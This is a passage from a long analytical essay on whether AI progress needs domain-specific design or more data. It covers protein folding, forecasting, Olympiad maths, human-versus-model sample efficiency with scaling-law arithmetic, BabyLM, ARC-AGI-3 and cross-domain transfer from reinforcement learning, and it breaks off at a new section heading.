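| | CAMEO22 | CASP14 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, largest version | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold came close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier set but was well behind on the harder one, where ESMFold did even worse despite its specialised architecture. Neither SimpleFold nor ESMFold compares a protein with related ones, as AlphaFold 2 does. This may explain most of AlphaFold 2's lead, although the programs differ in other ways too. If so, the hardest domain knowledge to replace was the evolutionary information supplied for each protein, rather than the triangle operations. All three programs also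 relied on experimental structures that biologists had spent about half a century collecting.

### Forecasts and tables

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as hourly electricity demand. In *The Inevitable End of One-Architecture-Fits-All-Domains in Time Series Forecasting*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop looking for one network design to forecast every kind of time series. Weather depends on terrain and air pressure, while share prices depend on news and other markets. A model that receives only past measurements can't use this information, so some of its errors are unavoidable however large it becomes.

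Ma and colleagues also argue that there is too little data for scale to solve the problem. In one widely used collection, traffic and electricity each have nearly 200,000 time points, but four other domains, including health and the stock market, have at most 2,500 between them. Designs meant to work in every domain have made little recent progress on the standard tests. Ma and colleagues cite one study in which almost any of eight such networks could come first, depending on the settings the researchers chose, and another in which a single linear layer nearly matched much more elaborate designs.

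Practitioners rarely use these networks. Ma and colleagues reviewed forecasting contests and research in finance, weather, health and traffic, and found that people in each field had built their own methods. The winner of one contest to predict share prices combined hand-made input features with decision trees, a recurrent network and transformers.

This is good evidence that forecasting needs domain-specific inputs, but weaker evidence that it needs domain-specific learning algorithms. Transformers appear in the systems for weather, health and traffic, and people adapted them mostly by choosing the inputs. Ma and colleagues suggest using a language model to study each dataset and choose a suitable method. Each domain would still have its own model, but a general system would adapt it.

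General forecasting models have also had some success. Amazon's Chronos, released in 2024, uses a language-model design and was trained on many time series and on artificial data. On 27 datasets it had not been trained on, its forecasts were about as accurate as those of models trained on each dataset. This makes it a useful default, though it doesn't resolve the problem of missing information that Ma and colleagues raised.

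The best evidence for a general method comes from tables, such as patient records with one row per patient. Noah Hollmann and colleagues trained a transformer called TabPFN on millions of artificial tables generated from random networks of cause and effect. It uses the labelled rows of a new table to predict the missing labels, without further training. They reported in *Nature* in 2025 that, on classification problems with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. TabPFN resembles the networks trained on random programs to approximate Solomonoff induction, but its prior was chosen to suit tables, and people still have to decide which measurements the tables include.

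### The Mathematical Olympiad

In mathematics, a general method replaced a specialised one within a year. Google DeepMind attempted the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and DeepMind had trained it on millions of formal problems using a method based on AlphaZero. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a hand-built engine for geometric deduction. After people translated the problems into formal language, the systems solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while the students had nine hours in total.

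In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both language models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limit. The contest's graders marked Gemini's work, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's answers.

These models no longer needed a formal language or a geometry engine, but at least one still had plenty of domain-specific data. Google said it had trained Gemini with reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and had given it a selection of good solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at run time, but published too little for outsiders to judge how much of the training was mathematical.

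### The price of an example

The cost of replacing built-in structure with data depends on the price of each example. In the vision experiment, a transformer overtook a convolutional network between 9 million and 90 million images. If a labelled image costs five cents, the extra 81 million images would cost about $4 million, which a large company could afford. If each example were a laboratory result costing $50,000, the same number would cost about $4 trillion.

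Extra computation is easier to obtain. If a developer's computing budget quadruples every year, that growth makes up for the ninefold advantage that Brehmer and colleagues measured at their largest budget in about 19 months. That delay would matter in a race between companies, but it would not stop a general method from eventually reaching the same performance.

Some data can be gathered only by waiting. Ma and colleagues argue that when a forecaster learns from a record of length T, its error can shrink no faster than 1/√T, however many sensors it uses. To halve that error, an economist with 50 years of monthly figures would need 200 years of them, which means waiting another 150. The limit is less severe for a series that follows a simple rule with little noise, as the tides do, but an economy probably isn't like that.

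Domain knowledge is most valuable in cases like these. Someone designing a forecaster for a power grid can build in the laws of electric circuits, so the forecaster doesn't have to learn them from a short record. In medicine, a company can't learn in one year what a drug does after twenty, even if it recruits a thousand more patients. To get the answer sooner, an AI system would have to work it out from other knowledge, such as an accurate model of the body, and somebody would have to collect the data to build and check that model.

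## How much data machines and people need

When one example costs $50,000 or takes ten years to collect, the most useful improvement to a learner is reducing the number of examples it needs. People seem to need very few. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a five-year-old speaks fluently after hearing a tiny fraction as many words as a language model is trained on. The shortfall version of the claim, that present algorithms are mediocre learners and better ones could be found, relies heavily on this comparison. But people and machines probably don't have roughly the same starting point, which they would need for the comparison to be fair.

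### Counting words

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) compared how much language people and models receive. He assumed that a child surrounded by talk hears up to a million words a month, or about 60 million by the age of five. A 20-year-old who has also read two or three books a week for years might reach 400 million. A child who hears little speech gets perhaps 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of five.

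Frank put the training data at 500 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 and about a trillion for DeepMind's Chinchilla. A token is usually a word or part of one, so we can treat token counts and word counts as roughly equal.

| Person | Words heard or read | Chinchilla's data as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 170,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 17,000 |
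| 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week | 400 million | 2,500 |

This is the gap of three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) that Frank reported.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gave a higher estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He assumed that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day, or about 210 million words by age 18. He put the training data of the best current models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is about 50,000 times the human figure, and a hundred trillion is about 500,000 times, which Patel rounds up to nearly a million. Taking other skills into account, he thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models.

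Frank and Patel used similar figures for people, so the gap grew because developers trained models on more text. The extra text made the models better, and they now know more law, chemistry and foreign languages than any one person, so the wider gap doesn't mean they became worse learners. The ratio of the two word counts compares how many words people and models took in, not how many each would need to reach the same ability.

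The figures for driving depend even more on what we count. Patel says that a teenager needs at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo or Tesla, even if we count the teenager's first 16 years as training. Waymo's cars have driven themselves for about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software. At 30 miles an hour, driving these distances would take about 70 and 3,600 times the waking hours in 16 years. If we count only 20 hours of driving lessons for the teenager, the ratios rise to over 300,000 and 16 million. Neither distance measures how much data the companies trained on, and Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles.

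### Would a larger model close the gap?

People may need less data than models simply because the brain is bigger. Patel compares its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, with about 5 trillion parameters in the largest models. Larger models learn more from each token, and we can calculate how much data this could save.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

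L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A and B are constants. We call A/N^0.34 the size term and B/D^0.28 the data term.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A compute-optimal model divides its budget between parameters and data so that no small trade between them would lower the loss. Making the model 1 per cent larger reduces the size term by about 0.34 per cent, while using 1 per cent less data raises the data term by about 0.28 per cent. At the best balance, these two effects cancel:

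0.34 × size term = 0.28 × data term

So the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the data term.

Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size term disappears, and the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without changing the loss. Cutting the data by a factor of k multiplies the data term by k^0.28, so

k = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Even an infinitely large model would therefore reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Making the model 20 times larger, to match the number of synapses in the brain, would reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed DeepMind's results and found slightly different exponents, which lower the limit from 8.5 to about 7.

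The saving is larger if the original model was trained on more data than is compute-optimal for its size. Developers often do this with small models because they are cheaper to run. If a model was trained on ten times the compute-optimal amount, an infinitely large model could match it with about 29 times less data. That is still far short of a factor of thousands, and Patel concludes that "humans are on a different scaling curve altogether".

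But the formula describes only transformers trained on internet text by gradient descent. A new algorithm could change any of the constants, including the exponents. Even simple changes can get more out of the same text. For up to four passes, repeating the same text works nearly as well as adding new text. In 2025 Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to those already in its training set, then used both in further training. With up to a trillion training tokens, this achieved up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. The method takes extra computation, but a company that has run out of text might accept that.

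The formula also measures prediction, and language models from 2022 already predicted the next token better than people. Someone who has heard 200 million words can learn a board game from an explanation, but would never match a leading model's loss on internet text. So the calculation shows that size alone can't greatly reduce the data needed for a given loss, but not how much data a machine would need to learn board games as easily as a person.

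### Evolution and the brain

People might need less data because evolution did some of the learning for them. Frank's possible explanations include built-in knowledge of objects and other people, and a brain layout that helps such knowledge develop quickly.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain a trained network. It has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only 1 or 2 per cent of it codes for proteins. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings for learning and good internal rewards, leaving each person to learn the details.

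This is a strong argument against inherited memories of particular facts, but a weaker one against inherited bias, because a small amount of information can save a lot of data. For example, the rule that physics works the same way in every direction can be written in one sentence, but a network with that rule built in can need many times less computation to predict how objects fall. The genome could easily hold a few thousand such assumptions.

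The dispute over whether the cortex is a general learner concerns the same question. People who think it is cite the ferrets whose hearing cortex learned to process visual input rerouted to it. They also cite blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show that some of them process these echoes largely in areas that sighted people use for vision. Critics answer that the same areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one area can cause a very specific disability, such as face blindness, which some patients never fully overcome. They argue that if any patch of cortex could learn anything, another patch should take over the lost function.

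The defenders reply that damage to hardware also destroys whatever it has learned, and that many stroke patients recover lost abilities. They say the layout is regular because of the wiring, since the area nearest the input from the eyes will learn to see.

Both sides may be partly right, because a flexible cortex can still start with useful assumptions. If people learn quickly because they start with many such assumptions, AI researchers would have to find those assumptions as well as the learning algorithm, or train a system until it learned them.

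### Sights, memories and prompts

Words are only a small part of what a child experiences. An online essay from 2026, which tries to explain most of the gap away, compared a child's visual input with a model's text. Measurements of guinea-pig eyes suggest that each human eye sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. After allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, that adds up to about 300 terabytes by age 12. The model's 40 trillion tokens of text contain about 20 terabytes, if each token carries about four bits. By this measure, the child has had 15 times as much data as the model.

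Byrnes answered in the comments that people blind from birth are about as capable as everyone else, except at tasks that need sight. He guesses that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data. If so, a blind child would receive less than 3 terabytes in 12 years, well below the model's 20. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading probably take in far fewer than 200 million words, and they are just as intelligent. So the volume of sensory data probably doesn't explain human learning. The kind of experience may matter more. Children can point, ask questions and test what happens, while a model in pretraining receives whatever text comes next.

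The brain also replays past experiences, so a person might learn from one event many times. Byrnes doubts that this makes the comparison fairer to machines. AlphaZero learned chess from about 40 million games against itself. He said that if later work showed AlphaZero needed only 100 games with the real simulator and could imagine the rest, he would still consider the 40 million figure important. And someone replaying a memory is mostly not paying attention to anything new, so replay takes the place of other experience. This doesn't apply to sleep, when the brain has little else to attend to.

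The essay's best argument is that sample efficiency depends on where we start counting. A trained language model can often pick up an invented notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once, without any change to its parameters. If we count a person's driving lessons but not the 16 years before them, we should count the text in the model's prompt but not its pretraining data.

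Byrnes replied that even after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, no existing algorithm could learn to drive a real car with 30 hours of practice. If one could, he argued, somebody would have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The essay's author blamed this partly on the limited computers in cars. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters. The author gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger network could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. That would be a big improvement, but it is still far more driving than 30 hours.

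Patel makes a related argument about models that have finished pretraining. AI companies pay for large amounts of expert work in each skill they want a model to have, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

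Evolution can't easily explain this difference, because the model has already been trained before it starts learning the new skill. But the evidence for the size of the difference is indirect. Patel relies mainly on job advertisements and on how much the data companies earn. Neither shows the least data that would have worked, because a company will keep buying examples for as long as they improve a product that millions of people use. To measure the difference properly, researchers would have to teach the same new skill to people and to trained models, and record how quickly each improved.

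### Games without the usual clues

A few experiments give people and machines more similar starting points. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game after removing clues that players normally rely on. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, disguised the ladders, made similar things look different, and turned the game on its side so that gravity seemed to pull sideways.

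People usually finished the original game in under two minutes. When the researchers hid all the main clues about objects at once, people took more than 20 minutes. Players moved almost at random, and many said they had to memorise which moves worked. On a smaller version of the game, a reinforcement-learning program did about as well with most of these clues missing, because it started without the knowledge that ladders are for climbing or that spikes are dangerous. It was slower when similar things no longer looked alike.

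So at least a factor of ten in human speed came from knowledge that players brought with them. The experiment doesn't separate inherited knowledge from knowledge learned since birth. It also doesn't show how much of the human advantage would remain without any prior knowledge, because the players still understood space and cause and effect, and still knew that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

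Atari games allow a more direct comparison. A standard test called Atari 100k gives a program about two hours of play on each of 26 games. EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero published in 2024, learns more from each minute of play by going back over old experience with its improved model of the game. Its median score was 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1.

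| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. It did best in games where quick reactions earned frequent points. In Private Eye, a player has to explore for a long time before scoring much, and people have the advantage of knowing what a detective does.

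These results are good evidence that gradient descent doesn't always need thousands of times more experience than a person. But EfficientZero V2 does far more computation for each minute of play than earlier programs did. It also learns every game from scratch, while people improve at new games partly because they have played others.

Dreamer 4, from 2025, applied a learned model to a harder game, Minecraft. It learned to simulate the game from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised entirely inside its own simulation. It became the first program to find diamonds without practising in the real game, and it used about a hundredth as much data as an earlier system that learned by imitation. In another test, it learned most of how actions change the game when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' keyboard and mouse inputs. A robot or a laboratory system might benefit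 greatly from this, because video is easier to collect than records of exactly what someone did.

### Language models on a child's allowance of words

The BabyLM challenge tests what language models can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller contest. This year's round keeps both limits and adds a contest in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

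The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the leading model, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so a network with no built-in rules of grammar can learn most of the grammar in this test from as many words as a child hears.

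Models do worse on harder grammar, such as forming questions from sentences with more than one clause. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first one would produce "is the boy who smiling is happy?" Children seldom hear examples that would rule this mistake out, so the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they must be born with constraints on grammar. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on amounts of text realistic for a child did barely better than chance on tests of question formation, and that going from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. Children have roughly adult grammar by the age of five, after about 50 million words.

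Most of the models also had an advantage that children lack, because they went over the same text between three and ten times. It hardly mattered whether the text resembled what a child hears. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn differently from children. They don't conclude that grammar must be innate, since a better general algorithm might still learn it.

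Progress at this scale has been slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) compares the entries with a baseline given to entrants, the previous winner, GPT-BERT. In the 100-million-word contest, the best entry scored 58.4 on a combination of language tests, while the strongest version of GPT-BERT scored 63.0. In the 10-million-word contest, the best entry beat the baseline by one point. Many teams tried giving their model easy text before hard text, but new training objectives and architectures did better.

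Charpentier and colleagues also found that 100 million words were too few for a model to learn reliably from its prompt. They cite earlier work in which the circuits needed for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. With present methods, the ability that makes large models look like quick learners therefore seems to require at least ten times as much language as a person gets by 18. This gap is much smaller than a factor of a million, but a model that has only just acquired those circuits is still far from learning board games.

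Adding vision can help with simple words. In *Science* in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. This was about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web scored about 67 per cent. The test covered only 22 everyday words, and its pictures came from the same child's recordings. It shows that a general learner can connect some nouns to objects without much data, but learning verbs or grammar this way may be much harder.

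### Learning a new game at human speed

The ARC benchmarks, which Chollet started in 2019, measure how efficiently a finished system learns something new. In the original version, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. This was very difficult for machines for years, but it no longer is. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

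ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games that come with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

The scoring rewards players who need few actions. For each level, it divides the number of actions a good first-time human player needed by the number the system took, and squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent.

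| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

These figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The harness is the software that connects the model to the game and manages the model's record of it. The standard harness is the same for every company, so 62.7 per cent is the figure to compare with earlier models. The other harness used features that OpenAI designed to help its model manage long records.

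A score of 62.7 per cent could mean that the model used about a quarter more actions than the person on every level, or that it matched the person on most levels and failed the rest. Either way, a general system can now learn many unfamiliar games with roughly as little experience as a person needs, which the best models could barely do in March. The difference between the two harnesses suggests that some of the remaining failures came from how the model kept track of its experience, not from being unable to work out the rules.

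But the score counts only actions in the game, not the trillions of tokens in pretraining, any practice on similar games, or the computation the model does before each move. So the results are strong evidence that language models can learn new tasks efficiently, but we can infer little from them about how much data it takes to make such a model. The games are also short and have a definite end, while learning a job takes months. What a model learns in a prompt disappears unless someone saves it or trains the model on it.

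### Sutskever's claim and the companies betting on it

In late 2025, before these results, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Their interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, contains the best-known statement of the case that something is missing.

Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. This might explain why a model can win a programming contest but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

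Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, since our ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. But our ancestors never needed to write computer programs, so he argues that people learn mathematics and programming well because they have a better learning algorithm, not because they inherited knowledge of those subjects.

This is a better argument than comparing word counts, but it has a gap, because a new skill can draw on old ones. Programming uses language, planning and a sense of cause and effect, and the last two had plenty of time to evolve. Inherited assumptions that are general enough could help people learn subjects that didn't exist when those assumptions evolved, and it may be impossible to separate such assumptions from a good learning algorithm. The distinction between the two would matter less to AI developers if the assumptions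 turned out to be few and simple.

Sutskever believes that machines can use the same principle, and said he has ideas about it that he can't discuss publicly. One possible obstacle he mentioned is that neurons may do more computation than researchers think. In that case, even a machine with the right algorithm might need much more computing power than estimates based on counting synapses.

Investors have put a lot of money behind this view. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. The Decoder reports in *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* that Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to develop systems that learn from far less data, possibly without gradient descent. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, was seeking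 between $500 million and $1 billion to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience.

The Decoder describes the companies' plans and funding but no experimental results, so the plans are evidence of what some experienced researchers expect but don't show that it is possible. Even if Core Automation reaches its target, a model that would train on 40 trillion tokens today would still need 400 billion, about 2,000 times as many words as a person hears while growing up.

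## Does training in one domain help in another?

If training in one field also improved a model in others, the model's need for large amounts of data would matter less. A developer could train a model on cheap programming exercises, and it would also get better at medicine.

To measure transfer, researchers might test a model on the same medical questions before and after training it on mathematics. If its maths score rises from 50 to 80 per cent and its medical score from 40 to 46 per cent, the transfer is six percentage points, a fifth of the improvement in maths.

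But the model had probably read a lot of medicine in pretraining. The maths practice may only have taught it to work through a problem before answering, or to put its answer in the place the marking program checks. That would help it use medical knowledge it already had, but would help much less in a field it had never read about. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, similarly attributes the strong transfer that researchers see in maths, programming and science to pretraining text, which covers all three heavily.

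### Transfer measured in data

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI found a way to express transfer as an amount of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some transformers on Python code from random settings. They trained others on ordinary text first and then fine-tuned them on Python, meaning that they continued the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. They then calculated how much extra Python a model without the pretraining would have needed to predict code equally well. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it followed a simple formula when Python was scarce:

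D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters, so pretraining on text was worth about 470 times as much Python as the model received. In the researchers' graph of the measured results, the figure is nearer 1,000, so the formula is accurate only to within about a factor of two here.

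The benefit shrinks quickly as the amount of real Python grows. With 3 million characters instead of 300,000, the formula gives a multiple of about 72. When very small models had plenty of Python, the pretrained ones ended up worse than those that had started from random settings.

The content of the pretraining data also mattered. When half of it was code in other programming languages, pretraining gave the same 40-million-parameter model the equivalent of about 545 million characters of Python, nearly four times as much as pretraining on text alone. Hernandez and colleagues still concluded that training on Python was much better than training on other programming languages.

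*Scaling Laws for Transfer* tested only one target domain, and measured only how well a model predicted text, so we can't use its formula to work out how much maths practice would help a doctor. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), examines the limit on how much pretraining can help, using a term it calls the transfer gap. Where that limit is low, a developer has to collect data from the domain itself.

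### Reinforcement learning on one subject

More recent experiments mostly concern reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models on 16 tests before and after this training. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the tests covered maths, programming, and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere.

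Individual models varied widely around these averages. Three models lost more than 20 points outside their training domains, while the others gained 1.3 points there on average. Only 10 of the 18 models improved in their own domains. On subjects other than programming, the 7-billion-parameter version of one programming model lost 23 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 24.

Because those models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Training on maths improved the model at maths and programming, but training on either maths or programming made it worse at the knowledge-heavy subjects. They concluded that transfer depends on similar patterns of reasoning, since maths and programming both rely on strict logical steps.

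The copy that practised the knowledge-heavy subjects improved at maths but got worse at the subjects it had practised, which is harder to explain. Hu and colleagues suggest that looser reasoning includes strict reasoning as a component, and that these subjects have too little in common for practice in one to help with another. Results also depended on the starting model. When the researchers gave maths practice to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model instead, it gained 6.5 points in maths and 1.4 points elsewhere.

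The training method may matter as much as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at maths and found that most failed to transfer their gains to other domains. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the same maths problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), while another was rewarded for correct answers (reinforcement learning).

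| Average score on | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, programming, planning and medical questions | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies improved at other kinds of reasoning, but imitation badly damaged the model's more ordinary abilities, while reinforcement learning improved them.

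Some of this improvement may not be transfer in the usual sense. About two-thirds of the reinforcement-learning gain in the middle row comes from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The model had come straight from pretraining, so it may have scored low at first because it hadn't learned to answer in the expected form.

The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Supervised training on those outputs also transferred well. A likely reason is that a model's own solutions are already close to what it would normally write, so learning from them changes it less. Consistent with this, Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning shifted the model's internal activity and word choice much less than imitation did.

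Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the internal features responsible for generalisation. They found a small set that helped with many different tasks. Disabling those features made models trained by reinforcement learning generalise worse, and amplifying them improved the original model, before reinforcement learning. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, but the improvement from amplification alone means the original model must already have had much of the ability.

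### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Exam questions are a narrow test of transfer because the model always does roughly the same thing. An agent, which is a model that takes a series of actions, also has to handle new controls and new kinds of feedback.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. On average, training in one environment raised the smaller model's success rate there by about 51 points and the larger model's by about 41. In the other four environments, the average gains were only 3.3 and 3.4 points.

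Training helped much more between some pairs of environments. Practice with the search engine raised the 7-billion-parameter model's shop score from 29 to 47 per cent, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. But practice in the grid world lowered its shop score to 10 per cent. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers think the model came to depend on that list.

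A developer can compensate for weak transfer by training a model in several environments, one after another. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in the shop and then in the crafting game, it scored 82.5 per cent in the game, slightly better than a model trained only there, and kept almost all of its performance in the shop. The agent could then handle both tasks, but somebody still had to supply both environments.

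Which environments are best for an agent that will later face something unknown? Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. Averaging their results across the unseen environments gives these success rates:

| Practised in | Before practice | After practice | After practice with distracting text |
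|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| Online shop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |
| Science laboratory | 24.8% | 22.5% | – |

Training in one environment always made the model worse in the others on average, but the loss was smaller after training on the puzzle or in the laboratory. Both have long descriptions of the current situation and tasks that take many steps. Realism mattered less, since training on the abstract puzzle left the model better at laboratory tasks than training in the household did, even though household tasks look far more like laboratory work.

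Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, so Liu and colleagues tested part of it directly. They added irrelevant details to the descriptions, such as the colour of a wall, so that the model had to pick out what mattered. This reduced the losses and almost eliminated them for the shop, but it didn't produce an average gain over the model's starting point in any of the three cases.

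They also found that training on a domain beforehand helped models keep their skill in it when they later practised another. Some models first imitated examples from the household, the shop and the laboratory. When one of these models later practised the puzzle, its shop score fell by 11 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a model without this preparation. The examples did not include the puzzle, and the prepared models lost more of their skill at it than unprepared models did when they practised in other domains.

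*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) proposes training a model on an ordinary simulated computer instead of in specialised environments. The model gets questions about material stored there, from fiction to news, and must learn to explore the computer to find the answers. This might work better because many jobs use the same few tools, such as files and programs.

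### Using the structure of an earlier problem

People can transfer their understanding of how something works, which is more abstract than a search technique. Someone who has worked out how one lock operates may recognise the same principle in a lock that looks completely different.

In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this with a virtual door and seven levers. A player has 30 attempts to find all three combinations that open the door, pushing two levers and then trying the door each time. In some versions, one lever unlocks three others, any of which opens the door. In other versions, any of three levers unlocks the one that opens the door. The researchers compared GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 with human participants in a 2018 experiment.

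On a single door described in text, the models did as well as people or better. People averaged about 21 attempts, GPT-5.2 and Claude about 16, and Gemini 9. But people were better at applying what they had learned to a new door with the same structure and a different arrangement of levers. They found their first combination there in 4.99 attempts on average, compared with 8.97 for people without the earlier experience. None of the four models found its first combination significantly faster with that experience. Gemini and DeepSeek found the second one faster, so they seemed to use the earlier structure only after a first success at the new door.

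Xiang and colleagues regard this as a qualitative difference between people and models, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. The people had solved an earlier door themselves, while the models only read its solutions in the prompt. Gemini also had little room to improve, because without help it needed 4.75 attempts to find the first combination, slightly fewer than people needed after practice. Newer models have since improved a lot on ARC-AGI-3, whose unfamiliar games also reward efficient exploration, so they might do better here too.

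### Evidence for broad transfer

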